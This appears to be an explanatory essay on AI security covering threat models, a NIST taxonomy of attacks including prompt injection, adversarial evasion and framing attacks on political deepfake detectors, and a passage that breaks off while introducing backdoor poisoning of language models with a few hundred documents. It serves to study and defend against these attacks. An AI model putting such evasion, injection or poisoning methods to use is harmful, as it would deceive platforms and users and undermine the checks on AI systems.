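# AI safety as a security problem, from attacks on AI models to deepfakes

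## How security engineers look at AI systems

Security engineering is the design of systems that must keep working while somebody tries to make them fail. Security engineers usually start by asking who might attack a system, what the attacker would want, what they could reach, and what resources the attack would take. These questions now apply to AI systems too. Most current AI systems are based on machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, and an attacker can exploit the learning itself. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks and the defences against them.

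Research on attacks against machine learning is older than chatbots. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first attacks on learned spam filters to 2004. The first known attack through training data followed in 2006, against software that learned to recognise computer worms. The report counts more than 11,000 papers on the subject from 2021 to July 2024. Over the same years, generative models, which produce text, images, audio and video, made AI a tool for attacks as well as a target.

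### Safety and security

Engineers use *safety* for protection against unintended harm and *security* for protection against deliberate attack. German has one word for both, and English speakers often confuse the two terms. Lin, Sun and Shroff explain the difference in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) with the example of Alice sending Bob a message over a noisy line.

Alice computes a checksum S = CRC(m) from her message m and sends both to Bob. CRC, or cyclic redundancy check, is a public function that reduces a message of any length to a short number. Bob computes the checksum of the message he receives and compares it with S. If static on the line has flipped some bits, the two numbers almost certainly differ, and Bob asks Alice to send the message again. With a 32-bit checksum, roughly one random corruption in four billion goes undetected.

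Suppose a forger, Eve, replaces Alice's message with her own, uses the public recipe to compute a matching checksum, and sends both to Bob. Bob's comparison will succeed every time. A longer checksum wouldn't stop her, and neither would a cryptographic hash, a much stronger kind of fingerprint. As *A Survey of Data Security* (2023) points out, an adversary who can write to the network can compute a new hash for the altered message. To stop Eve, Alice and Bob share a secret key k, and Alice sends a message authentication code, S = MAC(m, k), with her message m. Eve can still change the message, but without k she cannot feasibly compute the matching code.

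AI developers who download a model risk trusting a file that an attacker has replaced. *Modelstamp* (2026) describes the usual precaution, which is to hash the file and compare the result with a published digest. This check fails if the attacker can replace both the file and the digest, because the two will still match. A code computed with a secret key prevents this if the attacker doesn't have the key. But everyone who shares the key can make valid codes, so a code cannot prove which of them made it. A publisher who needs to prove that can use a digital signature, which is made with a private key and which anyone can check with the matching public key.

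Noise and a forger can alter a message in exactly the same way. Because noise is random, an engineer can measure how often it does damage and design for that rate, but a forger will deliberately look for the one case in four billion that does damage.

Lin and colleagues base their definitions on this contrast. They define AI safety as an AI system's ability to avoid unintended harm to people, environments or institutions despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. They define AI security as its ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. A medical model has a safety problem if it misreads an X-ray because of a flaw in the image, and a security problem if somebody tampered with its training data to skew its diagnoses. A system can be safe without being secure, or secure without being safe. For example, a driverless car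 may handle every ordinary road well and still be open to remote hacking.

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes safety from security by what the work is meant to protect, rather than by intent. Safety work looks at the harmful consequences of an AI failure, while security work looks at particular components and properties of a system, sometimes with less regard to the kind of harm that follows. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its developer's restrictions, is a security failure even if it yields only facts that any library holds and does next to no harm. People who disagree about whether such jailbreaks matter may do so because some have safety in mind and others security. Usage varies in prominent publications too. Lin and colleagues note that the International AI Safety Report of 2025 counts malicious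 use under safety.

Safety and security often overlap in practice. An attacker who takes over a car's controls has breached its security, and the crash that follows is a safety failure. An emergency shutdown is a safety device, but it offers little protection if an intruder can disable it. Qi and colleagues conclude that security is often a precondition for safety. Security also depends on safety, since an attacker can exploit a model's predictable bias. The two goals can also conflict, as training a model to resist attacks may make it less accurate on ordinary inputs.

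Security engineers traditionally protect three properties. *Confidentiality* means only people with permission can read something. A thief who copies a model's parameters, the numbers set during training, breaks it. *Integrity* means nobody can alter a system or its data without permission, so that the system does what its owner intended. Stickers that make a car's vision system misread a stop sign break it. *Availability* means legitimate users can use the system when they need it. Someone who floods a service with inputs that take so much computation that other users have to wait breaks it.

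### Threat models

Calling a system secure means little without saying whom it is secure against. Engineers therefore judge a defence against a threat model, which states an attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources. Lin and colleagues add the defender's side, which consists of an asset worth protecting and a vulnerability through which an adversary might reach it.

Suppose a bank opens accounts online by comparing a video selfie with the photograph on an identity card. A fraudster wants an account in somebody else's name, and almost any name will do. The fraudster can use the bank's app and make a handful of attempts, but cannot touch the model's training data. They know little about the model, unless the supplier sells the same product to anyone who asks, and they have a few evenings and a good home computer. A change in the attacker's goal, access, knowledge or resources can change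 whether the bank's defence is adequate, so a check that stops this fraudster may fail against an employee of the supplier.

*Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) lists questions for design reviews at Microsoft. One is "If your data is poisoned or tampered with, how would you know?" Others are about who can contribute to the training data, whether the team can roll back to an earlier version of the model, and whether the model gives out raw confidence scores that an outsider could record. The paper predates the widespread use of chatbots, and it ranks poisoned data as the greatest threat in machine learning. Its starting assumption, that an attacker has already compromised both the training data and whoever supplied it, is still a good one for reviewers.

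Attacks differ most in how much the attacker knows about the model and what access they have to it. A *white-box* attacker knows everything about the model, including its design, parameters and training data. A *black-box* attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. A *grey-box* attacker has partial knowledge, such as the design but not the parameters. Engineers test against white-box attackers because they are the worst case, although most outsiders start with only black-box access.

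The gap between attackers who know a model's internals and those who can only query it, known as black-box attackers, is smaller than it looks. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods can fool a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model, use full knowledge of it to work out an attack, and then try that attack on the real target, where it often works too.

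Attackers choose their methods partly by how much effort they take. Apruzzese and colleagues, whose findings Vassilev and colleagues summarise, studied a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake log-in screens that collect passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, they found 100 that had been manipulated to evade it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of using the mathematical optimisation common in the research literature, presumably because they didn't need it.

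Defenders have to decide how much to assume an attacker knows. In the nineteenth century, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs held that a cipher should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The mathematician Claude Shannon put it more briefly: "the enemy knows the system". Cryptographers rely on the secrecy of the key because it can be replaced in minutes, while a new design may take years and designs leak through former employees or through devices that anyone can buy and take apart.

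In machine learning, an *adaptive attacker* knows the defence and designs the attack around it. For a long time, researchers published defences that they had tested only against weaker attackers, and many of them later failed. Vassilev and colleagues describe how Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs, and how Florian Tramèr and colleagues later broke 13 defences with adaptive attacks. Testing a defence only against last year's attacks doesn't show that it can stop an attack designed for it, much as a checksum can detect accidental errors but not deliberate tampering by someone who can recompute it.

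Machine learning also makes Kerckhoffs's principle hard to satisfy. In a message authentication code, only the key is secret, and cryptographers can prove, under stated assumptions, how hard forgery is without it. An ordinary classifier has no key, so anyone who has its parameters can calculate which small change to an input will change the answer. Vassilev and colleagues note that the widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs cryptographers look for, so developers mostly adopt defences because they appear to work.

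A few defences have held up better, but they have drawbacks. In adversarial training, developers add manipulated examples with their correct labels to the training data, which usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to the input and returns the answer the model is most likely to give. This answer is mathematically guaranteed to stay the same under small changes to the input, but only below a certain size of change and typically for only some inputs.

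### The NIST taxonomy of attacks

NIST published the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues in March 2025 to give machine-learning researchers and security staff a common vocabulary. It separates predictive AI, such as a spam filter, from generative AI, and sorts attacks by the life-cycle stage at which they occur, the attacker's goal, and the attacker's capabilities and knowledge. The stages are training, when the model learns, and deployment, when people use it. Three of the goals are to breach the traditional security properties of confidentiality, which the field usually calls "privacy", integrity, and availability. For generative AI the taxonomy adds a fourth goal, misuse, in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on how the system may be used.

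| Attack | Stage of the life cycle | Property violated | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Deployment | Integrity | Stickers on a road sign cause a vision system to misread it |
| Poisoning | Training | Integrity or availability; in generative AI also privacy or limits on use | Spam full of ordinary words teaches a filter to block legitimate mail |
| Privacy attacks and model extraction | Deployment | Privacy (confidentiality) | Repeated queries reveal whether a patient's record was in the training data, or how the model works inside |
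| Prompt injection | Deployment | Integrity, availability or privacy; also limits on use | Text in an incoming email causes an assistant to forward private messages |
| Misuse | Mostly deployment; sometimes training | The owner's limits on use | A user's prompt gets a chatbot to answer a request that it should refuse |

The rows overlap because misuse is an aim and the others are mostly methods. Someone who poisons training data may plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, and that behaviour may be dropping all restrictions. Model extraction, which means copying a model's parameters or abilities through queries, is often a step towards another attack, since a black-box attacker who succeeds can then use white-box attacks. Prompt injection appears under every goal. Language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so a web page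 or an email can carry text that the model follows as if its user had written it, and the user is often the victim.

The stage is probably the most useful column for a defender. To defend against poisoning, engineers need to control who can write to the data or the model before anyone uses it. For evasion and extraction, they need to control who can send queries, how many they can send, and how much detail comes back.

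The table deliberately omits some dangers. Vassilev and colleagues leave ordinary break-ins, such as the theft of a model from a badly protected server, to existing work on cybersecurity, and they exclude faults that need no attacker. The table also omits the misuse of tools that work exactly as their makers intended, a gap that matters more for fraud and abuse. For example, a criminal who clones a voice with an unrestricted tool has not violated any property of that tool.

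### Scores, thresholds and error rates

That criminal is using *generated media*, which is images, audio or video that a generative model has made or altered. A *deepfake* is generated media that passes for a real person, place or event. This includes swapped faces and fabricated photographs of explosions, but not openly artificial pictures. Detectors are one response to deepfakes, and most of them are classifiers.

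A detector normally outputs a score, for instance between 0 and 1, where a higher score means that the item looks more like the fakes in the training data. A score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean an 80 per cent chance that the item is fake. To turn scores into decisions, the operator picks a threshold and flags everything above it.

A detector's true-positive rate is the share of fakes it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of real items it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging an item raises both rates, and raising it lowers both. Researchers often plot the two rates against each other for every possible threshold, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and report the area under the curve as a single measure of quality. An operator, however, has to choose one threshold, which corresponds to one point on the curve.

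Suppose a website receives 100,000 videos, of which 1,000 are fake, and its detector has a true-positive rate of 95 per cent and a false-positive rate of 2 per cent. The detector flags 950 of the fakes, along with 1,980 of the 99,000 real videos, so about two flags in three are wrong. If a stricter threshold lowers the false-positive rate to 0.1 per cent and the true-positive rate to 60 per cent, the detector flags only 99 real videos but misses 400 fakes. The better setting depends on the consequences of each kind of error. Marshall and colleagues ask design teams what a false positive looks like and what a false negative, a missed fake, would do. A newsroom that can check each flagged clip by hand will answer differently from a bank that releases money automatically.

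These rates describe a fixed set of test items, and an attacker doesn't have to use those items. Even an unskilled attacker can keep trying. If each new fake had an independent 95 per cent chance of being caught, at least one of 14 would more likely than not get through (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51). An attacker who can see the scores does even better, because each score shows whether the last change helped. Changing a fake until its score drops below the threshold is called *evasion*. The opposite, *framing*, pushes a real recording's score above the threshold so that the detector flags it as fake. Someone embarrassed by a genuine video might want to do this.

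### AI as target, weapon and guard

A detector under attack is an AI system that protects people from the output of another AI system. It helps to distinguish AI as the target of an attack, AI as the attacker's tool, and AI as a guard. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a draft guide for organisations, divides the subject similarly. Its heading "Secure" covers protecting AI systems, "Thwart" covers resilience against attacks that use AI, and "Defend" covers defenders' use of AI, for example to sift security alerts. NIST has since replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the project's name, and the *Cyber SI Profile* keeps the same three parts. NIST held working sessions on it in April and May 2026 and gives its status as "Reviewing Comments".

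The role AI plays in an attack determines where to look for a remedy. When AI is the target, the weakness is in a model or the software around it, and the remedies are technical, such as cleaner data, narrower permissions and less detailed answers. When AI is only the tool, there may be no AI system to repair. A fraudster who calls an accountant using a cloned voice exploits a payment procedure that accepts a familiar voice as proof of identity. Calling back on a number already on file may do more good than any detector. Security engineers call this an *out-of-band check*, which means confirming a request through a separate channel that the requester did not supply. It works for much the same reason as Alice's key, which is that the forger does not control it.

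Protective tools need the most suspicion, because people become less careful when they rely on them. Three kinds matter for deepfakes, and attackers can target each of them: detectors, face checks that compare a live person with an identity document, and readers that look for a watermark, a hidden signal placed in the content itself. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, whose face check several US states used for people claiming unemployment benefits, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its verification steps. Vassilev and colleagues report that some people wore masks, some used deepfakes, and others presented pictures or videos of somebody else. Federal prosecutors later said that a New Jersey man had used various wigs to verify fake driving licences through the same service, in a $2.5 million fraud.

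Attackers may try to fool watermark readers by removing the mark from a fake or adding one to a real picture. Vassilev and colleagues find no watermarking method that is robust under all circumstances. They also warn that a language model used to screen another model's inputs and outputs may fail on the same inputs as that model, in which case the screening adds no protection against them.

This way of thinking might also help AI safety. Vassilev and colleagues advise developers to assume that a model will produce malicious output if malicious people can access it, and to design applications that limit what such output could do. These limits also help contain a model that fails without an attacker. Testing against an adaptive opponent can also reveal rare failures that an average over ordinary inputs would hide. However, researchers dispute how much of AI safety is a security problem.

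## Evasion attacks on detectors of political deepfakes

In March 2022 a fake video showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his soldiers to lay down their arms. Later fakes carried false announcements that Moldova's president had resigned and that a candidate for the Irish presidency had withdrawn. Platforms use detectors to find such clips, but the person who uploads a clip controls every pixel of it. That person can alter a fake so that the detector classifies it as real (evasion), or alter real footage so that the detector classifies it as fake (framing).

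In *CivicBench* (November 2026), Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues introduced what they believe is the first benchmark to test detectors of political video against both attacks. Most of the detectors they tested failed completely after changes too small to see.

### Adversarial examples

Research on evasion attacks grew quickly after *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). Szegedy and colleagues altered photographs so slightly that people could hardly see a difference, and a network that had recognised the originals labelled a whole set of the altered versions as ostriches. They called such inputs adversarial examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a quick way to make them and used them as extra training data. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models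 Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, developed this into a form of adversarial training that remains a standard defence. Carlini and Farid (2020), in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, used adversarial examples against a leading detector of generated images. They measured its quality by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real image, which is 0.5 for guessing. With full access to the detector, they cut its AUC from 0.95 to 0.0005, so that nearly every fake scored below nearly every real picture. With no access, they still cut it to 0.22.

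One of the test pictures, an AI-generated portrait of a candidate for Congress from Rhode Island named Andrew Walz, had already fooled people. A 17-year-old student had invented Walz and made him a Twitter account, which Twitter verified. The detector first rated the portrait 87 per cent fake, but rated it 99 per cent real after a change that viewers couldn't see.

Random noise is far less effective than a targeted change. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still classified about half of them correctly. It classified none correctly after a targeted change about a sixteenth as strong. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this vulnerability mainly to networks responding to their inputs in a largely linear way, so that many tiny changes add up.

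Suppose a detector multiplies each of a million pixel values by a weight of either +0.00001 or −0.00001 and adds up the results. An attacker can move every value one step in whichever direction lowers the score, which reduces it by 1,000,000 × 0.00001 = 10. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only √1,000,000 × 0.00001 = 0.01, a thousandth as much.

### The clips and the attacker in CivicBench

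CivicBench contains 10,800 generated clips. Cakiroglu and colleagues wrote 1,350 prompts for scenes such as speeches, press briefings, debates and protests, and gave each prompt to eight video generators. In one clip, Naomi Solberg, opposition leader of the Meridian Front party, addresses the parliament of Norvenia. The politicians, parties and countries are all invented, so the team can share the clips without showing real politicians saying things they never said. Even so, one generator produced look-alikes of four heads of state, although no prompt had named them, and the team withheld those clips.

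They used only open generators, which anyone can download and run. Commercial services watermark their videos and block many requests to depict real politicians, so someone planning a political fake has good reason to avoid these services.

The benchmark's 2,632 real clips come from the White House, the US State Department, the US Senate, the Kremlin and public demonstrations. A final audit removed 14 clips of AI-animated portraits that the White House had uploaded.

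The team assumed a strong attacker, who knows everything about the detector and can change every pixel of the clip, but only by a limited amount, the *pixel budget*. A digital video stores brightness and colour as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and the team calls one step on this scale a grey level. A budget of 2 grey levels lets the attacker raise or lower each number by at most 2. The team tested budgets of 1, 2 and 4, and counted an attack as successful only if it still worked after they saved the clip in whole numbers. Carlini and Farid had found that rounding the pixels to save the image destroyed one of their own attacks.

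The main attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). The *gradient* lists how the detector's score would respond to a small increase in each pixel value. To hide a fake, the attacker shifts every value slightly in the direction that lowers the score. If this moves a value further from the original than the budget allows, the attacker pulls it back to the limit, which is the "projection" in the name. The gradient changes when the pixel values change, so the attacker recalculates it and repeats the process. For framing, the attacker follows the same steps but shifts the values in the direction that raises the score.

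Calculating the gradient requires white-box access. The team also ran an attack that uses only the detector's scores. It changes patches of the picture at random and keeps the changes that help fool the detector.

### When a clip keeps its label

The team set each detector's threshold so that it would wrongly flag 5 per cent of the real clips. Whether an attack works then depends on two distances. The *margin* is how far the clip's score lies from the threshold, on the correct side. The *reach* is the furthest that any change within the budget can push the score towards the threshold. In symbols, with score s(x), threshold τ and budget ε, a flagged fake stays flagged exactly when

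s(x) − τ ≥ r(x, ε),

where r is the reach. A real clip stays unflagged exactly when τ − s(x) > r(x, ε).

Take an invented detector with a threshold of 10 and a reach of 0.8 for each grey level.

| Clip | Score | Margin | Worst case at 2 grey levels | Worst case at 4 grey levels | Budget at which the label is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious fake | 16 | 6 | 14.4, flagged | 12.8, flagged | 7.5 |
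| Borderline fake | 11 | 1 | 9.4, missed | 7.8, missed | 1.25 |
| Real speech | 7 | 3 | 8.6, not flagged | 10.2, wrongly flagged | 3.75 |

The last column is the margin divided by the reach at 1 grey level. A detector's designers can increase this value by enlarging the margin or shrinking the reach. If the reach in this example were 75 per grey level instead of 0.8, a change of 0.08 grey levels would be enough to get even the obvious fake past the detector. The smallest change a pixel can undergo, 1 grey level, is about twelve times that.

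The condition is true almost by definition, since it applies the threshold to the worst clip that the attacker can produce. It is useful because Cakiroglu and colleagues measured that, for detectors built on an image model trained to resist attacks, the reach at 4 grey levels is 3.8 to 4.4 times the reach at 1. One small attack is therefore enough to predict, to within 11 percentage points, the share of clips that will survive a larger one. The prediction can be too optimistic because the true reach is unknown, since PGD finds one bad clip and a worse one may exist.

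### What one grey level does

The team tested six published detectors trained on a general collection of videos. Even before any attack, the detectors did badly on political clips, with AUCs from 0.448 to 0.781. At thresholds set during that training to target a 5 per cent false alarm rate, they flagged 10.6 to 15.1 per cent of the real political clips as fake.

The table shows three of them, along with two detectors designed to resist attacks. The CLIP probe uses CLIP, a general-purpose image model, to judge still frames. STREAM reads the compressed video file, and MV-MobileNet reads only the file's record of movement. Sina Mavali and colleagues built their detector on a version of CLIP trained on attacked images, and the CivicBench team built Tau-Anchor.

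| Detector | AUC without attack | Fakes flagged without attack | Fakes still flagged at 1 / 2 / 4 grey levels | Real clips flagged after framing at 1 / 2 / 4 grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP probe | 0.781 | 36.4% | 0 / 0 / 0% | 100 / 100 / 100% |
| STREAM | 0.714 | 30.9% | 0 / 0 / 0% | 100 / 100 / 100% |
| MV-MobileNet | 0.587 | 8.6% | 4.5 / 4.3 / 3.5% | 34.8 / 49.3 / 56.5% |
| Mavali and colleagues | 0.774 | 39.4% | 33.9 / 28.9 / 23.9% | 21.7 / 30.4 / 62.3% |
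| Tau-Anchor | 0.941 | 77.9% | 73.1 / 66.8 / 58.5% | 12.4 / 14.1 / 22.2% |

A change of 1 grey level hid nearly every fake from all six published detectors, and it made four of the six flag nearly every real clip. For STREAM, the typical fake escaped detection with a change of 0.08 grey levels, as in the example above. The samples are small because attacking a single clip takes minutes of computing. The attacks on Tau-Anchor used 225 fakes and 185 real clips, and those on most of the other detectors used no more than 80 fakes and 69 real clips. But the gap between 0 and 67 per cent is much too large to be due to sampling error.

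MV-MobileNet's figures look respectable beside STREAM's, but detectors of its kind can seem robust only because gradient-based attacks fail against them. To save space, a compressed video describes most blocks of pixels by pointing to the most similar block in the previous frame. These pointers, called motion vectors, jump from one block to another, so they give an attacker no gradient to follow. The CivicBench team found that the best match typically beats the runner-up by only 0.15 to 0.34 grey levels, and that only 5 to 11 per cent of blocks are certain to keep their motion vector after a change of 1 grey level. The team therefore attacked these detectors by trial and error through the real compression software.

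The measured performance of another defence also depended on the attacker used to test it. In *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors*, Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues (2026) raised one detector's accuracy from 81.9 to 97.15 per cent on an existing set of attack images. Other researchers had made those images before the defence existed, and Shahjahan and colleagues left out attacks that add noise because noise may visibly spoil a picture. The CivicBench team retrained the method for video and attacked it with full knowledge of how it works. The detector still flagged 2.3 per cent of fakes when the attack made changes of 1 grey level, and none at 2. Moving from images to video may account for some of the drop, and the retrained detector also gave unstable scores on different graphics processors. However, the original result applied only to current attacks, and an adaptive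 attacker can use others.

### What adversarial training gains

Adversarial training puts one optimisation inside another, and *Improving Deep Learning Model Robustness Against Adversarial Attack* (2022) describes the result as a single framework for attack and defence. The inner step looks for the change δ, within the budget, that raises the model's error L the most. The outer step adjusts the model's parameters θ to lower the error on the altered examples:

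min over θ of the average of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where x is a training item and y its correct label.

Tau-Anchor relies on training with attacked examples twice. It starts from an image model that other researchers had trained on attacked pictures, which keeps the attack's reach small. Cakiroglu and colleagues then retrained the model's last layers on videos that had been attacked to make fakes look real to the model and real clips look fake. They also added a penalty for attacked fakes that lie too close to the threshold, since those are the first to pass as real.

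Under attack at 2 grey levels, Tau-Anchor still flagged 66.8 per cent of fakes, while no earlier detector flagged more than 28.9 per cent. Of every 100 fakes, it missed 22 without any attack and another 11 because of the attack. On the real clips chosen for the framing test, false alarms rose from 8 to 14 per cent.

Most of Tau-Anchor's robustness seems to come from the general approach rather than from its own additions. The standard training method of Madry and colleagues, applied to the same image model, did about as well at 1 and 2 grey levels and fell behind only at 4. The team also retrained Tau-Anchor without attacked videos or the extra term. Of the fakes that both versions caught before the attack, changes of 4 grey levels hid 33.3 per cent from the retrained version and 15.1 per cent from the full one. At 2 grey levels the difference was only 8.7 percentage points, so the hardened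 image model provided most of the protection against small changes.

Tau-Anchor may do worse outside the benchmark, which the same team built. The benchmark's real and generated clips differ in frame rate, which alone would separate them with an AUC of 0.895, higher than any of the published detectors achieved. When the team used real clips with the same frame rate as most of the fakes, Tau-Anchor still reached 0.957. Training on clips from 2023 generators hurt it more, lowering its AUC on CivicBench to 0.791, about the same as STREAM's with that training. That version caught only 38 per cent of the fakes in a collection that includes clips from newer commercial generators such as Sora 2 and Veo 3.1, and 30 per cent after an attack at 2 grey levels.

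Platforms compress uploads, an advantage that the main test leaves out. Ordinary compression left 84 per cent of the successful evasions of Tau-Anchor intact, but shrinking the video to 360 pixels high and compressing it harder left only 14 per cent. An adaptive attacker would plan for this, so the team also ran an attack that took the shrinking into account. This attack hid no fakes from Tau-Anchor and did not make the detector flag any additional real clips as fake. At 4 grey levels, it made STREAM flag 38 per cent of real clips as fake.

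### Why most flags can still be wrong

When fakes are rare, most of Tau-Anchor's flags can be wrong too. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 political clips, of which 100 are generated, and the people behind them have attacked all 100 at 2 grey levels. Tau-Anchor catches about 67 of these, but it also wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 real clips, or 5 per cent. Only about 12 per cent of the 562 flags are right.

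In general, if a share π of the clips is fake, T is the true-positive rate and F the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

πT / (πT + (1 − π)F).

The attack makes little difference to this figure. Without it, Tau-Anchor would catch 78 fakes instead of 67, and about 14 per cent of its flags would be correct. Real clips outnumber fakes by so much that most flags are false alarms with or without the attack.

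The false alarm rate also depends on the kind of footage. Before any attack, Tau-Anchor flagged 8 per cent of the 185 real clips in the framing test, partly because that sample contains an unusual number of clips from legislatures, where false alarms are most common. On a platform with that mix of footage, Tau-Anchor would raise 792 false alarms alongside the 67 fakes it caught, so only about 8 per cent of its flags would be correct.

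The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.7 per cent for half the flags to be right while the detector still caught 67 fakes. A stricter threshold could achieve that, but it would let more fakes through. Carlini and Farid used the same 5 per cent rate and called it high, given how rare generated images were at the time. A fact-checking team might reasonably use a detector like Tau-Anchor to decide which clips to look at first, but if a platform automatically labelled every flagged clip as fake, most of the clips it labelled would be real.

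### Framing and the liar's dividend

Attackers can also cause false alarms deliberately. Suppose somebody films a minister taking a bribe. An ally of the minister downloads the video, changes its pixels by 1 grey level and uploads the copy. The platform's detector flags the copy as fake, and the minister can cite this apparently neutral verdict to reporters.

Carlini and Farid found framing harder than evasion. To get half of the real images misclassified, they had to alter just under 7 per cent of the pixels, compared with 1 per cent for fakes. Tau-Anchor shows a similar difference: its typical real clip withstands changes of about 11 grey levels, and its typical fake about 7. The difference hardly matters for an unprotected detector, because both attacks are far too easy. Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Calibrated Detection of Authentic Multimedia Content*, attacked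 six image detectors in both directions at 8 grey levels. Five of the six caught fewer than 9 per cent of fakes even before the attack, so their failure under evasion means little. But all six had recognised most of the 1,000 real images as real, and after framing the best detector recognised only 11 of those images.

Framing has a weakness that evasion lacks, because the original file still exists. A newsroom that gets the original from the person who filmed it can run the detector on that instead and compare the two copies. This out-of-band check works even if the detector is poor, but somebody has to ask for the original while the story is still in the news.

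The larger worry is what the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called the *liar's dividend*. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, anyone caught on camera can claim that the recording is fake. Cakiroglu and colleagues give an example from September 2025, when President Trump said that a video of objects being thrown from the White House was AI-generated, after his team had indicated that it was real.

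*The Liar's Dividend* (2024), by the political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, provides the best experimental evidence on whether such denials work. In five survey experiments, the researchers showed more than 15,000 American adults reports of real political scandals, followed by invented responses from the politicians. Falsely calling a written report misinformation won back more support than staying silent or apologising, but the tactic largely failed against video.

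That is reassuring about video, but perhaps only for a while. The experiments came before today's video generators, and people may trust footage less as they see more good fakes. Participants also had only the politician's word, with no platform label to support the denial. Framing would supply such a label.

Hashmi and colleagues propose certifying some pictures as authentic instead of classifying every picture as real or fake. Their method tests how well a generator can reproduce a picture. If the generator reproduces it poorly, the method certifies the picture as authentic, with a threshold set to let through about 1 per cent of fakes. Everything else counts as "plausibly deniable", including real pictures that a generator can reproduce well. This avoids labelling real footage as fake, but it gives a liar a credible excuse to dismiss any recording that fails the test, and more recordings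 will fail as generators improve.

### Attackers without inside access

PGD needs the detector's parameters, which a platform can keep secret. An outsider has to prepare the attack on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target, an effect called *transfer*. Two groups measured transfer between deepfake detectors in 2026, and their results seem to conflict.

*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) tested five detectors against changes of up to 9 grey levels. PGD succeeded 99.6 per cent of the time when the attacker had full access to the detector, and 89.8 per cent when the attacker had prepared the image on a detector of a different design. On images from a collection that none of the detectors had been trained on, the figure was 66.7 per cent. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) trained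 60 detectors and tested every pairing with changes of up to 8 grey levels. On average, an attack prepared on one detector fooled another only 7 per cent of the time with one method and 20 per cent with a second.

Much of the difference probably comes from how similar the detectors were. All five in the study by Serrano and colleagues were trained on the same videos, so the attacker's stand-in shared its training data with the target in every test. Mamede and colleagues varied the design, the training data and the pretrained model each detector started from, and found that sharing any of these helps the attacker. With their more successful method, sharing a type of pretraining added about 21 percentage points and sharing training data about 19. Many developers start from the same few public models, so an outsider may be able to guess a good stand-in. The two groups also counted successful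 attacks differently. Mamede and colleagues left out fakes that the target had missed before the attack, while Serrano and colleagues counted every attacked image that was misclassified, which may include errors the detector would have made anyway.

The low averages also understate the risk, because an attacker can try more than once. Mamede and colleagues measured how often at least one altered version of an image would get past the target if the attacker prepared versions on many different stand-in detectors. The rate was 64 per cent even when they excluded every stand-in that had the target's design or its full set of training fakes. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that the attacker can try 60 to 80 versions of each image and find out which one worked.

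Adversarial training helps against transferred attacks, but only on images like those used in training. Serrano and colleagues trained their detectors on adversarial examples from three attacks and all five detector designs. This cut the success rate of attacks transferred from other designs from 68.7 to 6.2 per cent on images from the training collection, but made no real difference on an unfamiliar collection, where 55.8 per cent succeeded before and 57.0 per cent after. Some narrower kinds of training made the detectors easier to fool on the unfamiliar images. Tau-Anchor kept more of its resistance on unfamiliar generators, perhaps because it starts from a much larger model already trained on attacks on a wide range of images.

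An outsider needs feedback from the detector most of all. An attacker who can read the detector's scores may not need a stand-in for it. In CivicBench, the attack that uses only scores defeated STREAM at 1 grey level on all six clips that the team chose as illustrations. An attacker who sees only whether a label appears can still upload one version after another. A platform can make both approaches harder by keeping scores private, limiting repeated uploads of nearly identical clips, and delaying the label. But if the detector is on sale or free to download, the attacker can run all these trials without using the platform.

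## Poisoning a language model with a few hundred documents

An attacker who cannot access a finished model may still be able to tamper with the data it learns from. Large language models start with *pretraining*, in which they learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text, mostly from the public web. Anyone can publish on the web, so anyone can try to plant text in the training data.

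In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They planted a backdoor with 250 documents in every size of model they tried, although the largest had learned from over 20 times as much text as the smallest. Their result challenged the assumption in earlier studies that such an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, which for the largest models means an impractical amount of text.

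### Availability, targeted and backdoor poisoning

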